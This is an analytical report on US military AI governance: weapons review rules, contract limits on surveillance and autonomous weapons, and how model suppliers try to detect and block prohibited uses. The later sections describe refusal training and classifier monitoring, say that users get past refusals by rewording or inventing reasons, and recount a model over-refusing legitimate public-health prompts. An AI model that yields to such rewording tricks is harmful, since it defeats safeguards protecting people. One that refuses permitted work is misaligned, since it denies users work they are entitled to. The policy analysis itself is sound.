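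An update every three weeks would give the lawyers about 17 versions a year to review. The Department is trying to save time on counter-drone weapons with a September 2026 memo. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that lawyers should finish their reviews within ten days of receiving the required information. The services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk.

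Ten days could fit within a three-week cycle if test results for the new version were ready at the start. Deciding which changes are material is harder. In our example, an engineer who looked only at overall accuracy would have called the update an improvement and sent nothing to the lawyers.

Lawyers could instead approve a set of limits, such as mistaking no more than one ambulance in a thousand for a target, and have an automated test block any version that exceeds them. As with the weapon trials discussed earlier, a version would have to classify about 3,000 pictures of ambulances without a mistake, not just 20, to show that it meets this limit. A change of mission or target type would still need a full review. This method would not work with the in-field learning the Department has requested for Swarm Forge, because the weapon would change after the test.

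The Department's new software rules help with part of this. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that teams have had to record the models, versions and significant datasets they use to generate or test software since September 2026. A person must also approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions. Investigators could use good records to identify which software version was involved in a strike on an ambulance, but someone still has to test for that mistake beforehand.

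### British and French rules

The British Ministry of Defence takes a broader approach in Joint Service Publication 936 (JSP 936), *Dependable AI in Defence* (2024). JSP 936 covers AI across British defence, whether or not it is part of a weapon, so it applies to both a document summariser and a target-nomination tool. Senior officers are responsible for applying the policy in their parts of the ministry, and they published a progress report, *Laying the Groundwork* (UK Ministry of Defence, 2025).

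This coverage suits general-purpose models better because it applies whether or not a model counts as part of a weapon system. It also means reviewing many more products. British policy calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" when a weapon system identifies, selects and attacks targets. This wording is about as flexible as the American standard, and likewise does not require a person to approve each strike.

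France has renounced fully autonomous lethal weapons, but its Defence Ethics Committee defined these narrowly in 2021, as weapons that can change their own operating rules beyond a set framework and act without any assessment by human command. The committee accepted weapons with some autonomy inside limits that commanders set. A loitering munition could therefore be acceptable in France if a commander had fixed its area, duration and type of target. One that changed its own list of target types during a mission would come much closer to the class that France has renounced.

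All three governments wrote these policies for themselves and can rewrite them. The American ones are changing fastest.

### Who can change or waive the American rules

President Trump ordered an update of Directive 3000.09 on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to update it and called for a review every year after that. No new text seems to have become public by early December, so outsiders must still rely on the 2023 version.

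The memorandum does not specify whether the update should loosen the directive. It calls for faster adoption, but also for "rigorous" testing and for AI that people can monitor and correct. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a shift in priority from governance to speed, and the law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) thinks the order could lead to a major change in autonomous weapons policy.

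A revision of the military's targeting doctrine includes a new chapter on systems in which AI initiates actions and people monitor them, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. The doctrine says the speed of future war may require "completely autonomous systems". The chapter calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but does not supply them. The Department approved the revision in April without announcing it, and the latest public edition dates from 2018.

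The Barrier Removal Board can waive any requirement not imposed by statute, so it could weaken the directive without changing its text. The Department of War strategy lists testing and certification among the "blockers" to be removed, and on a plain reading the board could waive both the directive's testing duties and its senior reviews. A lawyer could object that the directive reserves waivers of senior review to the Deputy Secretary, who outranks the official in charge of the board. That objection might only send the request to the Deputy Secretary, because the board can also escalate a case for immediate resolution.

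The board cannot waive the law of war or the statute that requires operational testing of major weapons programmes before full-rate production. That statute does not cover smaller programmes. The strategy does not require the board to publish its waivers.

The under secretary for research and engineering runs this board and is one of the three officials who review an autonomous weapon before development. Since August 2025 he has also overseen the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which is responsible for speeding up the adoption of AI and for applying the ethical principles. He may therefore have to review a weapon carefully while also removing whatever is delaying it.

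The directive requires the military services, Special Operations Command and the defence agencies to submit their weapons for review. It does not list the planned Autonomous Warfare Command, which may become another gap. Vincent reports that the new command's planners meant to discuss "service-like authorities" with Congress by the end of December 2026. If the command gains the power to develop its own weapons, an updated directive should add it to the list.

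### Fewer people to apply the rules

The Department can also weaken a rule without waiving it, by leaving too few people to apply it. Its Responsible AI Division, which helps developers follow the ethical principles, had filled three of its ten authorised posts in February 2026 and was unlikely to fill the rest. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) cites these figures from an October report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress.

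The GAO also surveyed officials from ten AI projects, some of which identify targets. Four said that their project's requirements did not align with the Department's responsible-AI tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment. Most of the ten teams had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets. The Department has more than 300 such projects and some of the ten were at an early stage, so a failure rate for all of them cannot be estimated from these answers. The tenets are easy to neglect because they come from a memo that offers non-binding guidance to staff.

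In 2022, the Department set itself 64 responsible-AI tasks. According to Bureaucracy Times' *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets* (2026), it had completed 35 of them, or about 55%, by April 2026, against a target of 76% for the previous fiscal year. The Department tracked finished tasks but had no measure of their effect, so even completing all 64 would not show that its AI had become more trustworthy.

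The staff cuts at the independent testing office affect the directive more directly. The office sets standards for realistic tests, approves test plans for major programmes and decides what data to collect after a weapon enters service. When an update gives a weapon a new operating state, the directive calls for further tests "as directed by" the office's head. With so few staff, the office may miss many updates that need these tests. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig (2026), the office planning the Autonomous Warfare Command can influence testing priorities across the services and is developing a buying process that emphasises rapid testing and fielding.

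### The case for speed and the reply

The Department's first argument for speed is that commercial AI improves quickly. If a review takes a year, several better models may be available by the time the forces receive the one reviewed. In his January strategy, Hegseth described military AI as a race and told staff to weigh risks "as if we were at war". In GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*, Emil Michael, the under secretary who runs the board, said that speed "defines victory in the AI era". Trump's memorandum adds that competitors already use military AI with little regard for human oversight, and that AI can make operations more precise and reduce harm to civilians.

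A base commander who expects a drone attack tonight may be safer with a jammer that has passed some of its tests than with none. The September memo therefore tells commanders to weigh the risk of waiting as well as the risk of using the equipment, and allows temporary approvals when tests show low or manageable risk.

Critics reply that the Department is removing safeguards without explaining what will replace them. Defense One objects that the January strategy does not cover the ethical use of AI, which could leave commanders to interpret older policies in different ways. EPIC, a privacy group, says in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the June memorandum offers only nominal support for constitutional rights. Human Rights Watch considered even the 2023 directive inadequate. The GAO treats better testing as a way to field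 weapons sooner and made 13 recommendations with that aim in December 2025, according to *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025).

The directive already provides for defending the base against the drone attack. Supervised weapons that defend a staffed installation against incoming drones need no senior review, nor do jammers that use non-lethal force against equipment. In other emergencies, the Deputy Secretary can waive the review.

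Senior review also probably causes little of the delay, if no weapon was known to have gone through it by 2019. The delays that Courtney found come from authorising software to run on military networks, which is a separate procedure. The Department could shorten that procedure by accepting another service's security checks, without cutting any test of whether a weapon hits the right target.

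## How contracts define permitted uses

A limit in a supplier's contract is harder for the Department to remove than one in Directive 3000.09, because the supplier must consent. The limits in AI contracts began as the companies' own policies.

### From company pledges to negotiated terms

In 2018 Google pledged to keep its AI out of weapons and certain kinds of surveillance. It dropped the pledge in 2025, a year after OpenAI deleted a ban on "military and warfare" from its terms of service, as Biddle recounts. Both companies could make these changes without anyone's consent because they had set the limits themselves.

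Google's pledge covered technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people. This wording fits a missile seeker better than a general-purpose model. If a model mostly summarises reports and sometimes ranks targets, injuring people is not its principal purpose. The word "implementation" might have covered the ranking, but Google would have had to rule against its own customer to apply the pledge that way.

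Anthropic relaxed its usage terms for national security customers but not for others. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes this history, mostly from undisputed evidence. US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and in March 2025 the Department began using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work. By January 2026, the usage policy for the Department's platforms permitted offensive cyber operations, foreign intelligence analysis and some intelligence collection. The policy had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

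The ordinary terms can interfere with government work. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem.

Press accounts of Anthropic's limits differ. Fortune (2026) reported in February that the company also banned "lethal" and "kinetic" military uses, which would rule out most help with a strike. The court's narrower account is more likely to be right, because the Department later said the existing terms "clearly permitted" the use of Claude in an active military operation.

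### The 2025 prototype agreements

The Intercept sued over the July 2025 prototype agreements, with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, and obtained more than 400 pages of documents. OpenAI's award was an "other transaction agreement", a contract exempt from most federal procurement rules, which leaves more of its terms to negotiation. The Department initially committed only $1.9 million, about 1% of the $200 million ceiling, according to GovConWire's *OpenAI Books $200M DOD OTA for Frontier AI Prototyping Work*.

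Biddle found that the agreements cover much more than the sale of software. The Department may brief the companies on its missions and the threats it faces, and give them test data for military uses. The companies advise the Department on its AI strategy, run simulated crises with its staff and forecast the risks of their next models. They also agreed to refine their models for areas that include intelligence analysis and "autonomous systems", a phrase that could mean armed drones or software that processes invoices. Anthropic signed an agreement that named autonomous systems, although it refuses to let Claude power fully autonomous weapons.

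Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI engineer, told Biddle that companies have a conflict of interest when they report on the risks of their own products. Her objection also applies to usage policies, since the supplier decides which uses its model is not ready for. But the supplier has tested the model more than anyone else, so the Department would lose useful information if it ignored the supplier's view.

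At least one of the 2025 agreements, OpenAI's, left the company's own usage policies in place. TechSpot's *OpenAI lands $200 million Pentagon contract to develop AI for national security* reports that, according to the company, the contract required the Department to comply with them. This can be risky for the buyer because, unless the contract fixes a version of the policies, the supplier could edit a web page to forbid a use that the Department already depends on.

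Many users never deal with the supplier. The Department reached Claude Gov through partner platforms, and the partners accepted Anthropic's usage policy. The best-known partner is Palantir, whose Maven Smart System used Claude. Anthropic's limit therefore had to appear in two contracts, one between Anthropic and the partner and one between the partner and the Department. If the partner omits the limit from the second contract, the Department can use the model in a forbidden way without breaching its own contract. Anthropic could then complain only to the partner, which may not want to confront a major customer.

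Questions between a developer and the Department can pass through vendors, and their meaning can change on the way. An unnamed Anthropic executive once asked a vendor of military support software about Claude's use in an operation. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations for the Department, later cited the question as evidence that Anthropic was hostile. The court could not tell from the record whether the executive had doubted that the use was moral or only that Claude could do the job. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told the Department that the company did not object.

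### The "any lawful use" instruction

After taking over the Department's AI work, Michael read its existing contracts. He told Pirate Wires (2026) that Biden administration officials had been careless in signing the first deals with Anthropic. In autumn 2025, the Department told Anthropic that it could join GenAI.mil only if it dropped every usage restriction and let the Department, its contractors and its subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses".

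In the Department of War's January 2026 strategy, Hegseth extended this demand to all suppliers. He ordered the under secretary for acquisition to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days, a period that ended on 8 July. An integrator that signs such a contract needs matching rights from the company that made the model, so the instruction also affects suppliers that never deal with the Department directly.

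The strategy separately calls for models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Even when a contract permits a use, a model may refuse it, because developers train models to refuse some requests. That may be why one document called for OpenAI to provide models with "minimal refusal rates", though both parties told The Intercept that the final contract lacks the phrase (*The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, 2026).

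The Department's announcement of 1 May 2026 is the best public sign of how far the instruction has spread. It allows eight companies' technology on classified networks for "lawful operational use". Warren (2026) lists the companies as SpaceX (which now owns xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. She asked Hegseth whether all eight had the same terms, and whether any had received narrower language than the Department offered Anthropic. The Department has published only this general wording, so Google's terms can't be compared with OpenAI's. Biddle found an entirely redacted section on "System Oversight" in OpenAI's contract and no such section in the papers on Google and xAI. But the government had not yet released those two companies' contracts for classified networks, where such a section would most likely be.

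The Department's main argument for the open clause is that elected officials and the law should decide how the armed forces fight. *Pentagon's Anthropic Request Is Simple, Common-Sense* (Salcedo, 2026) reports that the Department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, called the request "simple" and "common-sense" and said no company would dictate operational decisions. The clause also spares officers who can choose among several models from having to learn several lists of forbidden uses, and commanders from having to wonder during an operation whether a supplier will call a use a breach.

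Amodei objected that the clause protects people only where a law already does. He told Michael that US law permits domestic surveillance, according to The Next Web's *The emails that broke Anthropic and the Pentagon apart* (2026). Warren adds that no law prohibits the Department from using lethal autonomous weapons in war. Government lawyers are also the first to decide what the law allows, and a supplier may never see their opinion.

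Parnell replied that the Department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, "which is illegal" (Borzou, 2026, *US Accused of Using AI For Spying, Killer Robots*). If he is right about the law, a contract term forbidding it would not stop the Department from doing anything lawful. The Department could still object, because a supplier could use the term to dispute borderline cases that the Department's lawyers had cleared. The disagreement is then about who decides what counts as mass surveillance, and the drafts the two sides exchanged support that reading.

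### Anthropic's two exceptions

Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions during the talks but kept two named exceptions, for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Amodei and Michael traded emails and draft language from 4 December 2025 to 4 March 2026. The emails became public at the end of June, and *Read the Tense Emails Between the Pentagon (Former Uber Exec) and Anthropic* (Dellinger, 2026) includes the court document containing them.

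Amodei presented both exceptions as judgements about the product. In an email of 15 January he wrote that the exceptions came from Anthropic's knowledge of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and that he was not second-guessing how the Department runs its operations. Anthropic also told the court that removing the limits would contradict the values on which its founders had built the company, a reason that no test result could change. Amodei offered more than once to help the Department move to another supplier if it could not accept the terms.

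Michael called the guardrails "just not workable". He also told Amodei that the Department does not distinguish between defensive and offensive weapons, The Next Web reports. Although the same missile can defend a ship or attack one, Directive 3000.09 does make this kind of distinction when it exempts some defensive weapons from senior review.

Missile defence was the hardest case for the weapons exception. Michael said in a court declaration that, at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders told the Department to call them in real time if it needed an exception. In Semafor's *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*, Anthropic's spokesman called a similar account "patently false" and said that every draft from the company had allowed missile defence. An officer can fire at once if the contract itself permits missile defence, but a requirement to ask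 first would give Anthropic a veto during an attack, and the Department would be right to refuse such a term. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no evidence in the record that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy.

The Department's drafts qualified its commitments with phrases such as "as appropriate", The Decoder reports, citing The Atlantic. This wording lets the Department decide when to keep a promise to avoid a particular use. On 27 February, the last day of talks before Hegseth's deadline, his team was ready to delete those words.

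The remaining issue was that Michael wanted permission to collect and process unclassified commercial data on Americans, such as location records, according to a New York Times report also cited by The Decoder. TechYes' *Anthropic pentagon discussions ai deal* (2026) quotes a memo in which Amodei wrote that the Department had offered to accept Anthropic's terms if the company deleted a phrase about "analysis of bulk acquired data". He called this "very suspicious". The memo is one side's account, written in anger, but it agrees with the newspaper's report on what the final dispute was about.

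The phrase was important because companies already collect and sell this data. It is unsettled whether the Fourth Amendment, which protects people against unreasonable searches, applies when an agency buys a file of phone locations rather than tapping a phone or searching a house. Without AI, the size of the file gives some protection, since nobody has time to study a million people. Amodei argued that a model can combine harmless-looking records of where people go, what they read and whom they know into a full portrait of anyone's life, at scale (summarised in Fortune, 2026). A ban on surveillance that did not mention analysis might leave the Department free to do this with data it already owned.

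On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the formal designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk, Michael sent new contract language and wrote that the two sides were "very close here", but they did not reach an agreement.

### OpenAI's terms

OpenAI signed its contract for classified networks on 27 February, as the talks with Anthropic were failing. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) reproduces the main clauses. They allow the Department to use the system for "all lawful purposes" and then describe limits, most of which refer to existing laws and policies.

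The system may not "independently direct" an autonomous weapon "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". It also may not take over other high-stakes decisions that the same rules reserve for a person. Any AI in autonomous or semi-autonomous systems must go through rigorous testing under the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09.

The first version ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' "private information". Critics soon noticed that this wording did not stop the Department from using personal data bought from brokers (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Anyone can buy that data, so it is arguably not private.

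OpenAI and the Department amended the contract on 2 March. The Department may not "intentionally" use the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. It accepts that this prohibits "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring", including with commercially acquired personal data. OpenAI says the Department also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, will not use the service without a new agreement.

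The published record doesn't establish why the Department accepted this amendment, which resembles what Anthropic had asked for a few days earlier. The most likely reason is that the amendment uses the word "deliberate", which allows more than a ban on analysing bulk data would. The Department's relations with the two companies may also have influenced the decision.

OpenAI describes broader limits than its contract sets. Its first announcement and a later statement to Biddle both list "no use" of its technology to direct autonomous weapons, without mentioning what policy requires. The Intercept concludes that the deal ultimately allows any use the government considers legal. That is close to the truth for weapons, but since the amendment it is probably too strong for purchased data, because the ban appears to cover tracking that the law may permit. The Department could reply that the amended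 clause begins "Consistent with applicable laws" and so forbids only what the law already forbids. On that reading, though, the sentence on commercial data would add almost nothing, and courts usually try to give every sentence of a contract some effect.

### Five uses under the three wordings

The table applies three wordings to five uses: the open clause "any lawful use", Anthropic's two exceptions as the court described them, and OpenAI's clauses as amended in March.

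| Use | Open clause | Anthropic's exceptions | OpenAI's terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising foreign intercepts | Permitted if the interception is lawful | Permitted | Permitted, but not for the NSA and similar agencies |
| Profiling Americans from purchased data | Permitted unless a law forbids it | Prohibited if it is "mass" surveillance | Prohibited if it is "deliberate" |
| Ranking targets for an officer to approve | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |
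| On-board engagement under jamming | Permitted within the law of war | Permitted if a person chose the target | Impossible with a cloud model |
| Allocating targets in a swarm | Permitted within the law of war | Unclear unless a person chose each target | Permitted unless law or policy requires human control |

All three wordings permit a model to summarise a call between two foreigners abroad, and Amodei accepted lawful foreign intelligence work in his public statement. OpenAI's terms are the strictest here because they limit who may use the system. An NSA analyst could not use OpenAI's model to summarise the call, though an army intelligence officer may be able to. If one of the speakers is an American recorded by accident, the summary probably still falls within OpenAI's terms because of the word "intentionally", and a single call of this kind is not mass surveillance.

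**Purchased data.** Suppose the Department buys location records for a million phones in an American port city to find foreign agents watching a naval base. A model profiles each phone's owner and flags 50 suspects. Nearly all the people it profiled are Americans with no connection to the case.

Anthropic's exception most likely prohibits profiling a million people in an American city because of the scale. Under OpenAI's terms, the Department could argue that it was deliberately tracking foreign agents and that the Americans' profiles were a by-product. OpenAI could answer that anyone who profiles that many people in an American city is deliberately tracking Americans. Both readings are reasonable, so it is unclear whether OpenAI's contract prohibits the profiling.

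Suppose one officer uses purchased data to trace the movements of an American journalist. This is deliberate, and OpenAI's terms prohibit it. But surveillance of one person is hard to call "mass", so Anthropic's exception may permit it. The court's description of the exception doesn't specify how many people must be watched for surveillance to count as "mass". If 10,000 officers each profile ten Americans, the Department has profiled 100,000 people, although no single officer has done anything on a mass scale.

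The word "intentionally" also excludes mistakes. Anthropic warned the Department that Claude might end up "collecting more information about U.S. persons than the user intended". For example, an agent asked about one foreign company could compile files on its American customers without the officer who gave it the task intending that result.

Under the open clause, the answer in each of these cases depends on surveillance law, which the two sides disagree about. Warren notes that the Department regularly buys large commercial datasets that include Americans' personal data, so the question is practical.

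None of the three wordings stops a model from ranking targets if an officer approves each strike. Anthropic's exception concerns autonomous warfare, but here a person decides. OpenAI's terms forbid the system from taking over decisions that need a person's approval, and here the officer gives that approval. Neither contract, as published, sets a minimum time for the decision, so the suppliers' limits don't prevent rushed approvals like those reported for Lavender.

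When an operator marks a truck and the drone's own computer finishes the attack after jamming cuts the radio link, a person has chosen the target. Amodei accepted "partially autonomous weapons, like those used today in Ukraine", so Anthropic's exception would permit this but prohibit a drone that searched for its own trucks. If a drone lost its truck behind some trees and locked on to a similar one, the contract would need a definition of target selection to determine whether the attack was allowed.

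The open clause permits even a drone that searches for targets by itself, provided the attack complies with the law of war. Directive 3000.09 would require senior review first, but it is policy, not law, so the supplier probably could not call the use unlawful if the Department skipped the review.

OpenAI's contract limits how its model can be used by restricting where it runs. The contract covers only cloud deployment, in which the model stays in a data centre and users reach it over a network. The company does not supply models for "edge" devices, such as the computer on board a drone. A jammed drone cannot reach the cloud, so OpenAI's model could not guide its final approach. The model could still help write the drone's instructions before take-off.

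**Swarms.** OpenAI argues that a cloud model cannot power fully autonomous weapons because they would need a model on the device. This argument is much less convincing for a swarm. In the earlier example of six armed drones that meet nine tanks, a model in a data centre could send each drone its target while the links still work, and simpler software on board could do the rest. OpenAI's model would then have chosen which tanks to attack while running only in the cloud.

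Under OpenAI's terms, the model is not acting "independently" if a commander has to approve its plan, no matter how quickly the commander does so. Without that approval, the model probably is acting independently, but the contract prohibits this only where law or policy "requires human control". Directive 3000.09 permits autonomous weapons that pass senior review, so a swarm that passed would seem to be allowed.

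Anthropic's exception has no such condition, so the Department's approval would not change whether it applies. The difficulty is deciding what counts as autonomous. Because the commander who ordered the drones to stop the tanks chose the type of target, the place and the time, the Department could call the swarm partly autonomous. Anthropic could reply that software chose whom to kill. The parties could avoid this dispute by stating which choices a person must make, for example by requiring an officer to mark each vehicle. That requirement would limit how many drones one officer could command.

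### When the law or policy changes

An "any lawful use" clause becomes stricter or looser as the law changes. If Congress passed Senator Slotkin's bill on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, every contract with this clause would become stricter when the bill took effect, without renegotiation. A repeal, or a new legal opinion from the government's lawyers, could loosen the same contracts just as quickly. A named exception stays the same until both parties agree to change it or the contract ends. The 2025 agreements ran for two years, so a named exception may need defending again fairly soon.

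OpenAI claims that its terms also stay fixed. It says the contract refers to laws and policies "as they exist today", so the Department would have to meet those standards even if it later relaxed its rules. The published clauses support this only in part. The sentence on testing gives the directive's date, 25 January 2023, but the sentence on human control has no date and refers only to what policy "requires". A court could read that as the policy on the day of signing or on the day of use. The explanation on OpenAI's website is evidence of what the company meant, but the Department did not sign that explanation.

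Whether OpenAI's terms follow current policy or stay fixed to the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 could soon matter, because Trump ordered an update that was due in September. If the new version let commanders field some autonomous weapons without senior review, terms that follow current policy would loosen too. Fixed terms would still hold the Department to the 2023 version, but that version is fairly permissive, since it never required a person to approve each strike. If the new version did require such approval, fixed terms would be less strict than the Department's own policy.

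Tying the contract to the policies in force on the signing date does not remove waivers either. The 2023 directive already let the Deputy Secretary waive senior review in urgent cases, and Hegseth had ordered the Barrier Removal Board seven weeks before OpenAI signed, so both powers were part of those policies.

The dated sentence on testing may be the strongest of OpenAI's weapons terms. If the board waived the directive's testing requirement for a new drone, the Department's staff would no longer be bound by it under their own rules, but OpenAI could still argue that the contract separately promises "rigorous verification, validation, and testing" for any weapon that uses its model. The Department could answer that because the sentence begins with "Per", it only describes what the directive requires. The contract could have prevented that argument by stating that the tests remain a condition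 of use even if the Department waives its own rule.

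## Whether a supplier can detect and stop a prohibited use

A supplier can enforce a limit in its contract only if it knows the customer has crossed it, and on a classified network it may never find out. Biddle recounts that when Bloomberg News asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the US military had used his company's tools in the strike on the Minab school, he said he did not know.

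Suppliers can train a model to refuse prohibited requests, screen its inputs and outputs, run it on servers they control, send staff to work with the customer, inspect records afterwards, or cut off the customer's access. Some of these measures can block a use without the supplier learning of the attempt, and others reveal a use only after it is over. Most depend on access that the customer has to grant.

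### What Anthropic could see of Claude Gov

The most detailed public account of such measures comes from Anthropic's lawsuit in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. According to the court, the commercial version of Claude has three layers of protection. Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and intentions. Monitoring software detects activity that the company considers harmful and can sometimes intervene in real time. Customers also accept a usage policy.

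Claude Gov has much weaker monitoring. Its monitor records a risk score for prompts but cannot intervene in what the model does, and Anthropic cannot see the scores or the Department's prompts. The court therefore called the usage policy "a purely contractual limit". Someone with access to the Department's systems could presumably read the scores and notice a breach, but that person would not work for Anthropic.

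Anthropic also cannot access, alter or shut down a copy of its model after delivering it to the Department or a prime contractor. The company told the appeals court in Washington the same thing in April, saying that it had no "kill switch", according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026).

Most of these facts come from a declaration by Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector. Anthropic had a reason to stress its lack of control, because the Department had warned that the company might disable Claude during an operation. But the Department offered no evidence against the declaration and later dropped its claim that Anthropic could access deployed models. These facts helped Anthropic in court, but they also mean that its two exceptions, on mass surveillance and autonomous warfare, depended almost entirely on the Department's willingness to respect them.

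### Training a model to refuse

Refusal training still works on a network that the supplier cannot reach, because its effects are stored in the model itself. Developers give the model many sample requests, reward the answers they want, and adjust its parameters until it declines certain kinds of request. The Intercept reports, for example, that the consumer version of ChatGPT declines to help prioritise targets for drone strikes.

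The Department can discover these refusals before it relies on the model. It and third-party cloud providers test each new Claude model with prompts that resemble real tasks, and the Department decides whether to deploy it. If a model refused to analyse a file of phone locations, the testers would probably notice, and the Department could ask for a different version or go to another supplier. Any remaining refusals are therefore ones the Department has accepted or the tests did not trigger.

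Users can sometimes get around a model's refusal by rewording the request or inventing a reason for making it. If the supplier cannot see the prompts, it cannot learn which tricks work and correct for them in the next version of the model.

Refusals can also block legitimate work, as they did in 2025 when the commercial version of Claude turned down prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency. A likely reason is that public health staff have to ask about dangerous diseases, and a model trained to be careful with such questions cannot confirm who is asking.

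Government lawyers repeatedly cited the CDC refusals against Anthropic. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found nothing in the record to suggest that the CDC thought the company had acted maliciously or negligently, or was unhappy with the repair. The incident is poor evidence of sabotage, but it supports the worry that a supplier's safeguards may block people the supplier never meant to block, including an officer who cannot wait for a fix during an attack.

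### The "minimal refusal rates" document

The Department seems to have wanted fewer refusals from OpenAI's models. The Intercept obtained a contract document, marked version P00003, under which OpenAI was to test and refine "OpenAI Mission Models". The document defined these as models that are designed for national security uses and "have minimal refusal rates". It did not specify which requests the models should stop refusing. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute told The Intercept that the phrase probably meant few or no safeguards.

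OpenAI denies that the phrase is in any executed contract. Its spokesman, Nate Evans, said the document looked like an early draft from the Department, and that OpenAI had rejected the wording and the Department had agreed to remove it. The Department's spokesman, Jacob Bliss, said the phrase does not appear in any active contract with OpenAI.

The Intercept had requested only final documents, and none of those it received was marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, withdrew the confirmation hours later, and eventually said it was not the final version. A separate paper that both sides signed on 6 February indicates that OpenAI agreed that day to an expanded version P00003. The contract of 27 February has a section with the same heading, but the government redacted all the text under it.

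An administrative mistake could explain all of this, and the two denials are specific, but outsiders cannot check them without the unredacted section. Even if the denials are accurate, the document is still evidence of what the Department asked for at one stage of the talks.

### Why a single request rarely reveals its purpose

Even a model that refuses exactly what its developers intended has to base its decisions on the text it receives. In the following example, an analyst sends a model four requests, each of which could be part of a permitted task or of the surveillance of Americans.

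| Request | Permitted task | Step in a prohibited task |
|---|---|---|
| Remove duplicate entries from a file of phone locations | Tidying records of the army's own work phones | Preparing purchased data on Americans |
| Find where each phone stays overnight | Checking that drivers return to base | Finding people's homes |
| Match a list of addresses to names | Updating a staff directory | Identifying the phones' owners |
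| List everyone who visited a certain building twice | Finding staff who need a security briefing | Listing members of a political group |

The purpose of the requests depends on who owns the phones, how the Department got the data and what someone will do with the last list. A prompt need not include any of these facts. Answering all four requests could help someone profile a city, but a model that refused them all would be useless for ordinary administration.

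A model that received all four requests in one conversation might recognise the pattern. But four analysts could send one request each, or a database program without AI could do the matching. An agent that carries out the whole task would have more of the context, although it too may identify the phones only by serial number.

Limits on weapons are just as hard to apply. A request to assign six vehicles to nine locations so that the last arrives as early as possible could concern ambulances or armed drones. If engineers have built the model into a larger system, another program may write the prompt and leave out what the vehicles carry. Anthropic's exception also depends on whether a person chose the target, which happens outside the conversation. The model cannot check a user's claim that an officer will approve every strike.

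### Classifiers on inputs and outputs

A supplier can run a classifier, a separate program that scores prompts or answers for signs of a prohibited use. The classifier can stop an answer before the user receives it, or alert a reviewer. The supplier can update it without retraining the main model, and can have it assess a user's requests over several days together. It could then catch some patterns that no single request reveals, but it would still miss relevant facts that nobody entered.

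Because prohibited uses are rare, false alarms are the main practical difficulty, as they were for the target lists discussed earlier. Suppose the Department's staff send a million prompts a day, and 100 of them serve a prohibited use. A classifier that catches 90 of these and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest will flag about 5,090 prompts, of which about 5,000 are harmless.

If the classifier blocks everything it flags, it blocks 5,000 legitimate requests every day. If it alerts a reviewer instead, and each review takes five minutes, the reviews take about 424 hours a day, a full day's work for 53 people, who all need security clearances. The supplier could set the classifier to flag less, but it would then miss more of the 100 prohibited prompts.

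### OpenAI's claim about cloud hosting

OpenAI argues that its limits are easier to enforce than Anthropic's because it keeps control of the model. Its service for classified networks runs only in the cloud, with a set of safeguards the company calls a "safety stack". OpenAI says it has "full discretion" over these safeguards, and that by running and updating classifiers it can "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines.

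| | Commercial Claude | Claude Gov | OpenAI's classified service, as OpenAI describes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the company detect misuse? | Yes, in real time | No, it cannot see prompts or risk scores | Yes, with classifiers that it runs |
| Can the monitoring software intervene? | In some cases | No | Not specified |
| What can the company change after deployment? | Its own service | Nothing in a deployed model | Its classifiers |
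| Are company staff involved in use? | Not normally | Only to answer feedback and requests during testing | Yes, cleared engineers and researchers |

If this description is accurate, OpenAI could discover a breach that Anthropic could not. But cloud hosting lets a supplier see how its model is used only if the supplier controls the servers or has a right to read the records kept on them. Third-party cloud providers also handled Claude Gov, but Anthropic could not see how the Department used it.

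In 2023 OpenAI prohibited military use of its models, but employees later revealed that the Pentagon had used them through Microsoft's Azure service, according to TechRadar. Microsoft had a licence to the technology, and OpenAI's policies did not apply to that service.

The contract clauses that OpenAI has published do not mention its discretion over the safety stack. That promise appears in the company's explanation, and the redacted section on "System Oversight" may also contain it. The Intercept (2026) objected in March that OpenAI had released only snippets, so the public had to trust the company and the government. Amodei was harsher. In a memo to his staff on the day his rival won the contract that his own company had lost, he called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater."

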